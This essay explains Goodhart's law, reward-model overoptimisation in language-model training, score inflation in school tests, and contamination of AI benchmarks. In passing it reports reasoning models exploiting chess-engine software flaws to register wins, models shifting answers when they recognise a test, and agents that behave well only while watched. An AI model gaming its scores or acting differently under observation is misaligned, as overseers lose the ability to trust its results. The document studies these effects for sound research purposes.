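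Comparing two models' scores measures progress only if the setup stays the same. GPT-6 Astra gained 55 points over GPT-5.6 Sol on the standard harness, but comparing them across setups, 99.9% against 7.8%, suggests a gain of 92. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. With retained reasoning and summaries, GPT-5.6 Sol still reached only 38.3% on the public games, so the harness alone cannot explain a score of 99.9%.

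## What happens when a proxy is optimised

A score can mislead even when nobody is trying to raise it. But people also admit, hire, pay and train on the basis of scores, which gives them reasons to look for high scores and to produce more of them. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes both this remark and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) reports that Donald Campbell, who co-invented the multitrait-multimethod matrix, noticed the problem before Goodhart.

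Neither wording explains why the regularity collapses or how much pressure it takes. Both the cause and the amount of pressure depend first on whether someone selects high scorers from an existing group or changes the group's members to raise their scores.

### Finding high scorers and producing them

Assume that everything in the artificial mathematics test, $X = 0.7C + 0.6N + E$, is normally distributed, and that a university admits a pupil who scored 3, three standard deviations above average. The expected value of each ingredient is its covariance with the score, multiplied by 3:

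| Ingredient | Expected value | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical ability $C$ | 2.1 | 1.47 |
| Test-taking skill $N$ | 1.8 | 1.08 |
| Noise $E$ | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The pupil is probably less able than the score suggests, but an ability of 2.1 is still higher than that of 98% of pupils. Stricter selection keeps raising average ability, even though the scores tell the university less and less about differences among the pupils it admits:

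| Pupils admitted | Average ability | Correlation of score with ability among them |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.70 |
| Top 10% | 1.23 | 0.37 |
| Top 1% | 1.87 | 0.29 |
| Top 0.01% | 2.77 | 0.22 |

Now take an average pupil who wants a higher score and has to work for it. Suppose that raising ability by $c$ costs $c^2$ in effort, while raising test-taking skill by $n$ costs only a quarter as much, $n^2/4$. The cheapest way to gain $g$ points is to

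$$\text{minimise } c^2 + \frac{n^2}{4} \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0.7c + 0.6n = g.$$

The solution is $c = 0.36g$ and $n = 1.24g$, so only about 25% of the gain comes through ability. A pupil who raises their score from 0 to 3 this way ends with an ability of 1.09, about half the ability the university can expect from a pupil it selected at the same score.

The comparison looks worse if the pupil would have worked anyway. One unit of effort spent entirely on mathematics raises ability by 1 and the score by 0.70. The same effort spent to maximise the score raises the score by 1.39 but ability by only 0.50. Making the score a target therefore roughly doubles the gain in the score and halves the gain in ability.

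These figures depend on how much effort each kind of improvement is assumed to take. If both took the same effort, 58% of the gain would come through ability. If effort were proportional to the improvement rather than to its square, and improving test-taking skill still took a quarter as much effort, none of the gain would come through ability.

Coaching can also make the test a worse measure of ability for later users. If some pupils get much more coaching than others, so that the standard deviation of test-taking skill doubles, the correlation between score and ability in the whole population falls from 0.70 to 0.49. Selection alone does not change this correlation.

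### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a proxy and its goal collapse. The goal is what the optimiser wants, which here is the construct. They distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect.

The university encountered regressional Goodhart, in which selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and suggests that Bayesian reasoning solves the problem. For the mathematics test, this means expecting an ability of 2.1 from someone who scores 3.

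*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, objects that Goodhart's original law does not seem to be about this effect. The objection is reasonable, because expected ability is 0.7 times the score for the top pupil, as it is for every other pupil. The university will be disappointed only if it treated the score itself as the pupil's expected ability.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes cases into a range where the old relationship between proxy and target no longer holds. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated 100,000 versions of a simple recommendation algorithm, using a proxy for users' satisfaction that underestimated how far people's tastes drift towards what they have already been shown. Across all versions, the proxy correlated at 0.8 with true satisfaction. But the version with the best proxy score had a true satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the version that satisfied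 users most.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a proxy that does not cause the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the length of an AI system's answers as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so length predicts quality, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. Similarly, coaching in test-taking skill can raise a test score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure.

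Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent whose aims differ from those of whoever set the measure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers told AI systems to win against a chess engine. Once systems such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 had inferred that the engine was too strong to beat by legal play, they often exploited flaws in the software to register a win. The forum post calls this category too broad to be very useful, and it does include both pupils who cram for a test and programs that tamper with their recorded scores.

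### Why rare, large errors matter

A proxy can be written as the goal plus an error. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that if the goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, stricter selection on the proxy raises the expected goal without limit, even when the goal and error are correlated. Their formula implies a slightly more general result. Under joint normality, if the proxy correlates positively with the goal before selection, selecting on it never lowers the expected goal, however strict the selection.

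Optimising a proxy works less well under other distributions. Suppose that the true quality of a group of candidates is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error in their marks has the same distribution in 99% of cases, but in the other 1% a marking fault raises its standard deviation to 10.

| Score | Expected quality without the fault | Expected quality with the fault |
|---|---|---|
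| 2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.87 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.53 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.08 |

A score of 8 is so improbable without the fault that it is reasonable to suspect a marking error, and a score produced by such an error gives almost no information about quality. The fault lowers the overall correlation between score and quality only from 0.71 to 0.58, so a routine validity study might not raise much concern. Among 1,000 candidates, however, about three will score above 6, and the top scorer will usually be someone whose work was marked incorrectly.

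The outcome depends on the tail of each distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of extreme values shrinks. A distribution is heavy-tailed if that probability eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two results about selecting cases whose proxy exceeds a threshold. Both assume that the goal has a finite mean and is independent of the error.

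- If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense called subexponential) and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected goal returns to its unselected average as the threshold rises. All the benefit of selection disappears.
- If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal grows without bound.

The difference comes from the most probable way to reach an extreme score. If quality and error are independent standard normal variables, a score of 10 most likely consists of a quality of 5 and an error of 5, since either one reaching 10 alone would be far less probable. If the error instead exceeds 10 once in 1,000 cases, a score of 10 most likely consists of ordinary quality and a very large error, because a normal quality exceeds 5 only once in 3.5 million cases.

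These theorems describe a limit that nobody reaches. The faulty marking in the table is technically light-tailed, because it mixes two normal distributions. Expected quality must therefore rise again eventually, but it returns to 1 only at a score of about 100.

Strict selection on a proxy can fail even when the proxy correlates almost perfectly with the goal, if the error is heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an error that followed a power law, with a standard deviation only 1/256 of the goal's. The correlation between proxy and goal was above 0.9999. As selection became stricter, the expected goal rose, then fell sharply back to 0.5, its average without selection. They suggest that with such errors it can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction than about $\sqrt{1/\rho^2 - 1}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation, which gives 14% for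 a correlation of 0.99. This rule is much too cautious for normal errors, as the admissions table shows. When the goal has a heavier tail than the error, extreme scores come mostly from the goal, so the proxy is excellent where selection is strictest.

The result of selecting on a proxy is harder to predict when the size of its error depends on the goal. Kwa and colleagues give an example where the goal is quality, which is normally distributed. The error averages zero at every level of quality, and only candidates with quality between −1 and 1 have any error. As the selection threshold rises, almost all the candidates who pass it come from that range, and their expected quality levels off. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because the better candidates in that range need a smaller error to pass the threshold.) El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a worse case, where the error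 has the same mean and variance at every level of the goal but a heavier tail where the goal is lower. Selection then drives the expected value of the goal to minus infinity, and checking the error's mean and variance at every level would not reveal the problem.

Maier and colleagues arrange such results into four regimes:

| Regime | Effect of strong optimisation | When it can occur |
|---|---|---|
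| Benign | The goal keeps improving | The goal has a heavier tail than the error |
| Weak | Further optimisation is useless | The error's tail is somewhat heavier |
| Strong | Further optimisation lowers the goal | The error's tail is much heavier |
| Catastrophic | The goal falls without limit | The error's tail is heaviest for the worst outcomes |

Other writers use these terms differently. Majka and El-Mhamdi use "benign" for cases like the university's, where the goal keeps rising although its correlation with the proxy fades, and "strong" for cases where the goal falls to its minimum. In the title of Kwa and colleagues' paper, "catastrophic" means only that the goal returns to its starting level.

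### Optimising a reward model on purpose

Developers of language models routinely optimise a proxy for human preferences, called a reward model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train the reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Too much optimisation against the reward model makes the answers worse, which researchers call overoptimisation.

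Measuring this with people is expensive because tracking small changes in quality takes many judgements. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, and treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth. They used it to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those comparisons. Then they optimised against the smaller models and tracked how the gold score changed.

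Gao and colleagues used two methods, best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, which is selection among existing cases. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. For both methods, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the answers had moved from the original model's. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 nats when $n$ is 1,000.

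The proxy score went up with more optimisation, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ is roughly the initial benefit of optimisation, and $\beta$ is how fast the benefit wears off. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$, these two points are far apart in $n$. If the gold score peaked at $n = 100$, the gain would not disappear until $n$ reached about 5 million.

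Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still fitted when they tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$. Other formulas might also pass this test. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's verdicts as the ground truth. A simple quadratic in $d$ fitted their data about as well as the reinforcement learning curve.

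Better proxies withstood more optimisation. As the reward model grew, $\beta$ shrank smoothly and the peak gold score rose. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Going through the same data four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, whereas using four times as much data improved it substantially.

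Gao and colleagues optimised language models of only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started out better and gained less, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement. KL divergence is therefore a poor measure for comparing optimisation pressure across methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

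If independent normal noise were the only cause, the gold score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues attribute its fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the optimised answers leave the range on which the reward model was trained. They did not expect adversarial effects, because their models were too weak for such strategies, and they warned that the curves might break down for stronger models. The chess experiment suggests that AI systems have since become capable of such strategies.

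Heavy tails do not seem to explain overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, using 30,000 random strings and 16,000 strings generated by a Llama chat model. The reward distributions were mostly close to normal, with one ambiguous case. A direct search for text with extreme rewards found nothing extreme enough to matter. Light-tailed, independent errors should not cause overoptimisation, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the quality of the text. The features that earn undeserved reward may be ones that people actively dislike. They also say that a better search might find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models might differ from the open ones.

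Gao and colleagues point out that their gold-model experiment covers the gap between the proxy and the labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want. If raters prefer answers that merely look right, a gold model trained on their choices will also score those answers highly, so its scores can keep rising while the answers get worse. The proxies were the same type of model as the gold model and may make the same mistakes, which would make overoptimisation look milder than it is. However, the gold model was trained on a limited range of answers, so some of the measured decline could be its errors on unusual text.

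### How much the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If true rewards are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, then the gain over the original model is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt.

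The best of $m$ normal draws is, on average, roughly $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above the mean. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers. If a fraction $p$ of answers suit the prompt, about $2pM$ of these do, and no one can use the data to do better than the best of them. A divergence of $K$ allows about as much selection as taking the best of $e^K$ answers. The lower of these two limits applies.

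More data therefore adds little to the maximum gain. With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 0.01$, the second limit is 8.7 nats, so the gain cannot exceed 4.2 standard deviations, however large the divergence. Ten times as much data would raise that maximum to only 4.7. In practice, the allowed divergence should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score for each amount. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noisy. The predicted form, $\sqrt{\log M}$, was clearly better only for the larger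 proxies. There is strong evidence that the highest gold score grows slowly, roughly logarithmically, with more data, but the square root is less certain.

The theory also predicts a plateau rather than a decline. It assumes an ideal proxy, which gives each answer its expected true reward given the data, and optimising such a proxy too far is wasteful but harmless. The decline that Gao and colleagues observed must therefore come from differences between trained reward models and this ideal. Aouad and colleagues only selected among or reweighted answers from an unchanged language model, and they leave human preferences and training the model itself to future work.

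### When a limit is enough

Proxies can still be useful despite these problems. The university does much better with its test than by admitting pupils at random, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments the gold score improved before it declined. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a related theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law. It concerns environments where random behaviour is harmless but a highly capable agent that pursues the wrong objective does great damage. Making unlimited optimisation safe in these environments would take an impractical amount of information about what people want. But with any amount of information, however small, there is some proxy that does better than no optimisation when it is optimised to some limited degree, provided that some of the equally good default behaviours turn out better than others.

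The theorem guarantees that such a proxy and such a limit exist, but it does not show whether a given proxy will help or where to stop optimising it. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because the true goal cannot be written down as a formula and the tail of the error is therefore unknown. They regard the strong regime as a plausible default for general-purpose AI and call for a principled limit on how far developers optimise it.

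The first part of this argument is more convincing than the second. Uncertainty about the tail is a reason for caution, but it is not evidence that the tail is heavy. Developers also don't have to predict the peak if they can recognise it as they pass it. They can stop when fresh human judgements stop improving, provided those judgements are good enough to show the decline and a short overshoot does little harm. Those conditions are realistic for a chatbot that becomes long-winded, but much less so for an agent that can do something irreversible or that behaves well only while people are checking. Maier and colleagues are mainly worried about such agents.

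Many developers penalise KL divergence to keep the trained model close to the original. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they caution that the result may depend on the training settings.

A limit on divergence can also fail completely. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small divergence, whether or not error and quality are independent. Suppose that the original model's reward exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. A policy that produces answers with rewards above 1,000 in 1% of cases, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average reward by about 10 or more with a divergence of 0.15 nats. A policy that produces rewards above a million in 0.001% of cases achieves the same increase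 with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the large rewards are errors, the answers are no better on average than the original ones. The proof shows that a limit on divergence would not rule out these policies, but it does not show that training would find them.

Capping the reward itself avoids this. In the example of the marking fault, an evaluator who takes a candidate with a score near 4.3 can expect a quality of 1.90, compared with 0.08 at a score of 8. But a cap discards real differences if the goal is also heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues mention a share-trading agent, which would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses if its reward were capped.

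Developers can also replace the proxy during optimisation. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model on fresh judgements $k$ times would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score, if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stayed the same each time. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, report that later experiments by Wolf and colleagues found that repeated retraining slowed overoptimisation, but with diminishing gains. They also cite work by Coste and colleagues in which combining several reward models substantially reduced overoptimisation.

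The mathematics test shows why combining measures helps. Suppose the university averages the test with teachers' ratings that depend on ability as much as the test does, but not on test-taking skill. Each unit of test-taking skill then adds half as much to the combined score. If pupils raise their scores in the way that takes the least effort, the share of the gain that comes through ability rises from 25% to 58%. If pleasing the teacher takes as little effort as learning test technique, the share is 40%, which is still higher than with the test alone.

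## Score inflation in school tests and AI benchmarks

Score inflation occurs when scores rise more than the construct they are meant to measure. In 1951, the test developer E. F. Lindquist warned that wide use of a test would weaken its correlation with the construct, because schools would teach what the test measures and neglect the rest. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, quotes the warning and argues that the pressure to raise scores has grown vastly since then. Validity evidence collected when little depended on the scores can't rule out later inflation. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, therefore want test developers to plan for high-stakes uses from the start.

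### Comparing two tests of the same subject

If pupils have learned more mathematics, they should do better on any reasonable mathematics test, including one that nobody prepared them for. Researchers therefore estimate score inflation by subtracting the gain on an unfamiliar or low-stakes "audit test" from the gain on the targeted test. Koretz (2013), in *Learning From Research on Test Based Accountability*, compares a test to a poll of 2,000 voters, whose answers matter only because they represent the electorate. A campaign that won over only those 2,000 voters would do very well in the poll but still lose the election.

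The comparison assumes that the second test, the audit test, covers the same content equally well. If the audit test includes topics that the schools were never meant to teach, real learning will raise scores on the first test more than on the audit test and look like inflation. If the two tests are too similar, the same preparation will raise both scores and hide the inflation. Koretz accepts that most studies cannot fully separate inflation from differences in content, but thinks a large enough gap makes inflation likely.

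Schools can raise scores in several ways. Suppose that a subject has two equally important halves, that the targeted test covers only one of them, and that the audit test covers both. Here are some invented gains, in points:

| What the school does | Tested half | Untested half | Whole subject | Targeted test | Audit test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches better | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Narrows its teaching | +4 | −2 | +1 | +4 | +1 |
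| Coaches | 0 | 0 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| Cheats | 0 | 0 | 0 | +3 | 0 |

When a school teaches only the tested part of a subject, pupils learn that part, but their scores should not be treated as a measure of the whole subject. Coaching exploits incidental features of the test, such as its format. Koretz cites a preparation book for the Massachusetts exam that advised pupils to memorise common side ratios of right-angled triangles, such as 3:4:5. Pupils could then answer questions on Pythagoras' theorem without understanding it. Comparing scores with those on an audit test can't distinguish coaching from cheating, because both raise the score on the targeted test alone, without improving the knowledge it is meant to measure.

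### An old test that nobody was preparing for

In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied third-grade pupils in a large, poor urban school district. Until 1986 the district used a commercial multiple-choice test, which they call Test C. It then switched to a similar one, Test B. In 1990, the researchers gave Test C again to 840 pupils in 36 schools.

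The scores are grade equivalents, in which 3.7 is the national average for the spring of third grade and each 0.1 is a month of schooling. The median school's mathematics scores were:

| | 1986 | 1987 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| District's own test | 4.25 (Test C) | 3.7 (Test B) | 4.3 (Test B) |
| Researchers' test | | | 3.83 (Test C) |

Scores fell when the district switched from Test C to Test B and then recovered, while performance on Test C slipped by four months. Newer national norms for Test C lower the 1990 result to a grade equivalent of 3.7, which is six months below the Test B result and the same as the median school's score on Test B when that test was new to the district. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but the simplest explanation is that the pupils of 1990 knew about as much mathematics as those of 1987 and were better prepared for Test B.

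Pupils might have made less effort on a test that did not count. To check this, the researchers gave other pupils a parallel form of Test B, which did not count either. These pupils scored within a month of their results on the district's own test, so low effort can't explain much. The researchers also wrote a test with the same content as Test B but different kinds of question, and adjusted for its difficulty using results from two other districts. Pupils scored seven months lower on it than on Test B in mathematics, and three months lower in reading.

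The reading results were less consistent. In 1990, the median school did about equally well in reading on Tests B and C. But its Test B score had risen by only a month since 1987, so there was hardly any gain that could have been inflated.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, objects that the study is hard to check because neither the district nor the tests have been identified. The researchers had to agree to anonymity to get access. Another district withdrew weeks before the testing because it feared the political consequences of being named. Later studies of whole states do not have this problem.

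### Kentucky and Texas

In the 1990s, Kentucky rewarded and penalised schools according to changes in their scores on a state test. Koretz compared the results with those of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples pupils and has no consequences for their schools. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.76 standard deviations on the state test and fell by 0.03 on NAEP. For comparison, small classes in Tennessee raised third-grade reading scores by about 0.25 standard deviations.

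The two tests are unlikely to define reading so differently. Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) also report in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* that Kentucky teachers credited the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills. The state had based its test on its own teaching standards, so matching a test to the curriculum does not prevent inflation. Koretz explains in Education Week (2008) that teachers can still neglect whatever a well-matched test leaves out and predict what it will include.

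Kentucky's pupils may have made real progress later. Their NAEP reading scores rose between 1994 and 1998, and Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reports that the increase remained after a researcher accounted for pupils the state had excluded from the test.

Texas had such large gains on its state test that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) found that fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations between 1994 and 1998, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP, the gains were 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for the other groups, about the same as in the rest of the country. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas improved by 0.25 to 0.43 on NAEP over a slightly earlier period, well ahead of the national trend. Some of the improvement was therefore real, although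 the state test again showed larger gains.

The gap between black and white pupils also followed different trends on the two tests, shrinking on the state test and growing slightly on NAEP. By 1998, it was about half as large on the state test as on NAEP. One possible cause is that schools with many poor and minority pupils may have spent more time on test preparation. Klein and colleagues also suggest that the state test may have been too easy for some pupils. If the strongest pupils are already near the maximum score, the others will seem to catch up.

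Another team at RAND, the research institute where Klein and colleagues worked, had just praised Texas for its NAEP results. That team had compared states after adjusting for their pupils' backgrounds, whereas Klein and colleagues had compared gains on two tests. Texas could do well for a state with its population and still have inflated scores on its state test, although Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes the two reports as directly conflicting.

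State tests have continued to show larger gains than NAEP, though the difference is much smaller than it was in Kentucky. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) compared 628 pairs of trends between 2009 and 2024 and found an average difference of about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. They do not treat the whole difference as inflation, because state tests may also better match what schools teach. Between 2011 and 2013 there was no average difference.

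Researchers still disagree about what causes score inflation. Phelps (2017), in *The “Teaching to the Test” Family of Fallacies*, rejects the idea that high stakes inflate scores by leading teachers to teach to the test. He points to John Cannell, a doctor who discovered in the 1980s that every state using a certain kind of test claimed to be above the national average, and who blamed cheating by educators. If cheating is the main cause, better security should solve the problem, but it would do little about narrowed teaching or legal coaching, and surveys of teachers provide good evidence of both.

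### New questions for old AI benchmarks

AI developers can inflate scores in similar ways. They can train a model mainly on tasks like those in the benchmark, teach it the answer format, or include the test questions in its training data. Including the test questions, known as contamination, often happens by accident, because developers train on vast amounts of web text and people copy benchmark questions onto many websites.

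The first large audit was of ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedure to assemble 10,000 new pictures. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on these than on the old ones. But a model that scored one point higher than another on the old pictures tended to score slightly more than one point higher on the new ones. We would not expect this if developers had merely been overfitting to the old test set during years of work on it.

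Most of the drop occurred because the new pictures were harder than the originals. Recht and colleagues had tried to make the two sets equally hard by matching pictures on how many people agreed with each label, but they had only a few people's judgements per picture. Some of the new pictures therefore looked clearer than they were by luck, just as some of the top scorers on a noisy exam are lucky. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, corrected for this and accounted for all but about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop.

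*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compared language models' scores on GSM8K with their scores on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems. People wrote the new problems and matched them to the originals by number of steps, size of answer and how often humans solved them. Some families of models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k, while the leading models of the time lost little. The drop tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K questions, with a correlation of about 0.6, so memorised questions probably explain part of the inflation. Even the worst affected models could still solve many of the new problems.

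Scores can also be too high when developers choose which results to publish. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by having people vote between two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few companies could test many private versions there and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and chance varied their scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

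Fresh votes after the release would remove this luck, but not the advantage of training on the arena's own data, which some companies had much more of than others. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on similar prompts roughly doubled.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming tasks. It had examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59% of them had checks that rejected working code. Leading models could also reproduce parts of the original solutions, which suggests that the solutions were in their training data. These two problems make each other worse, because if a check requires a function name that the task never mentions, a model that has memorized the original code will pass where a skilled programmer fails. At least 80 of the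 500 tasks (16%) are faulty, while the lead in Huang's example was two tasks.

### When rankings survive

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, interviewed about his new book in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He considers them broken but has studied why they drove progress anyway. He and others think part of the reason is that model rankings carry over to new data even though absolute scores often don't. The models kept almost the same order on the new ImageNet pictures. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) went further in *ImageNot*, using a collection as large as ImageNet but deliberately different from it. They retrained the main model designs from ImageNet's history on these pictures, and the designs ranked in the same order. A benchmark can therefore be used to find out which design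 is better, even if its scores mean little elsewhere.

Inflated scores can be trusted to rank models correctly only if inflation varies less between models than ability does. Suppose that model A would solve 80% of fresh questions and model B 78%, and that inflation adds 2 points to A's score and 8 to B's. The benchmark then shows 82% for A and 86% for B, which is the wrong order. The same inflation would not change the order if the models were 30 points apart. Rankings are therefore more trustworthy across a wide range of models than among the few at the top, which are the ones most buyers compare.

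Koretz likewise argues that comparisons between teachers would be sound if score inflation were equal for all of them, but his research indicates that it is not. In the 1991 study, most schools did somewhat worse on Test C than on Test B, but five of the 36 were at least a year behind and one was more than three years behind.

A state test can rank schools very differently from another test of the same subject. Klein and colleagues gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-grade pupils in 20 Texas schools a few weeks after the state test. Across pupils, the state mathematics test correlated at 0.46 with another mathematics test. Across school averages, the correlation was only 0.02, although averaging usually strengthens such correlations, and the three other tests correlated with one another at 0.71 to 0.88. One possible explanation is that pupils in the same school get the same preparation,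 which changes the school's average but not the pupils' order within the school. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and Klein and colleagues are reluctant to generalise from it.

AI companies may resemble schools in this respect. A company tends to prepare all its models in similar ways, so a benchmark could rank one company's models correctly but rank the companies themselves incorrectly. For example, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation came second in Chatbot Arena, while the version Meta released to the public came 32nd.

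Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found that newer language models beat older ones on MMLU and GSM8K even when both had been trained with the same amount of computation. When they gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks before the test, the advantage largely disappeared, apparently because newer models had already had more practice at that kind of question. Equal preparation makes comparisons fairer, but evaluators need to be able to train the models, and the results describe the models after extra training rather than the versions customers would get.

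### Respondents who give the desirable answer

Respondents can distort their own scores on a questionnaire. A patient who wants time off work can overstate symptoms on the GAD-7, and an applicant to the police can understate them. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Job Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) found that job applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than other people on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability, but only 0.11 higher on extraversion. Applicants may really differ from other people, but they are unlikely to differ mainly on the traits that employers like.

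A modest rise in the average score can badly distort selection. Suppose 30% of applicants exaggerate by one standard deviation, the rest answer honestly, and the two groups are otherwise alike. The average score rises by only 0.3 standard deviations, but if the employer hires the top 5%, about 77% of those hired will have exaggerated.

Language models' answers show a similar shift. *Large Language Models Display Human-Like Social Desirability Biases in Big Five Personality Surveys* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) reports that models' answers to a Big Five questionnaire moved towards the desirable end of each trait when each prompt included more questions, which made the personality test easier to recognise. GPT-4's answers moved by 1.20 human standard deviations. Reversing the wording of the questions reduced the effect but did not remove it, so the tendency to agree that Meyer and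 colleagues measured can't fully explain it. More generally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

Questionnaire designers can make people choose between two equally flattering statements, such as "I finish what I start" and "I stay calm under pressure". This makes it harder to exaggerate, but the answers mainly show which trait is stronger within one person, so it is also harder to compare different people.

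### What the remedies cost

Keeping questions private prevents most contamination. It also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes, which is how Land and Bikel found hundreds of questionable answers in public benchmarks. Everyone has to trust whoever holds the questions. To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the evaluator also has to send the questions there and trust the developer not to keep them.

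Replacing questions regularly makes a test harder to predict, provided the new questions are not just the old ones with different numbers. Texas wrote a new test every year, but the format and content hardly changed. Klein and colleagues suggest drawing questions from a bank of thousands, too many to drill.

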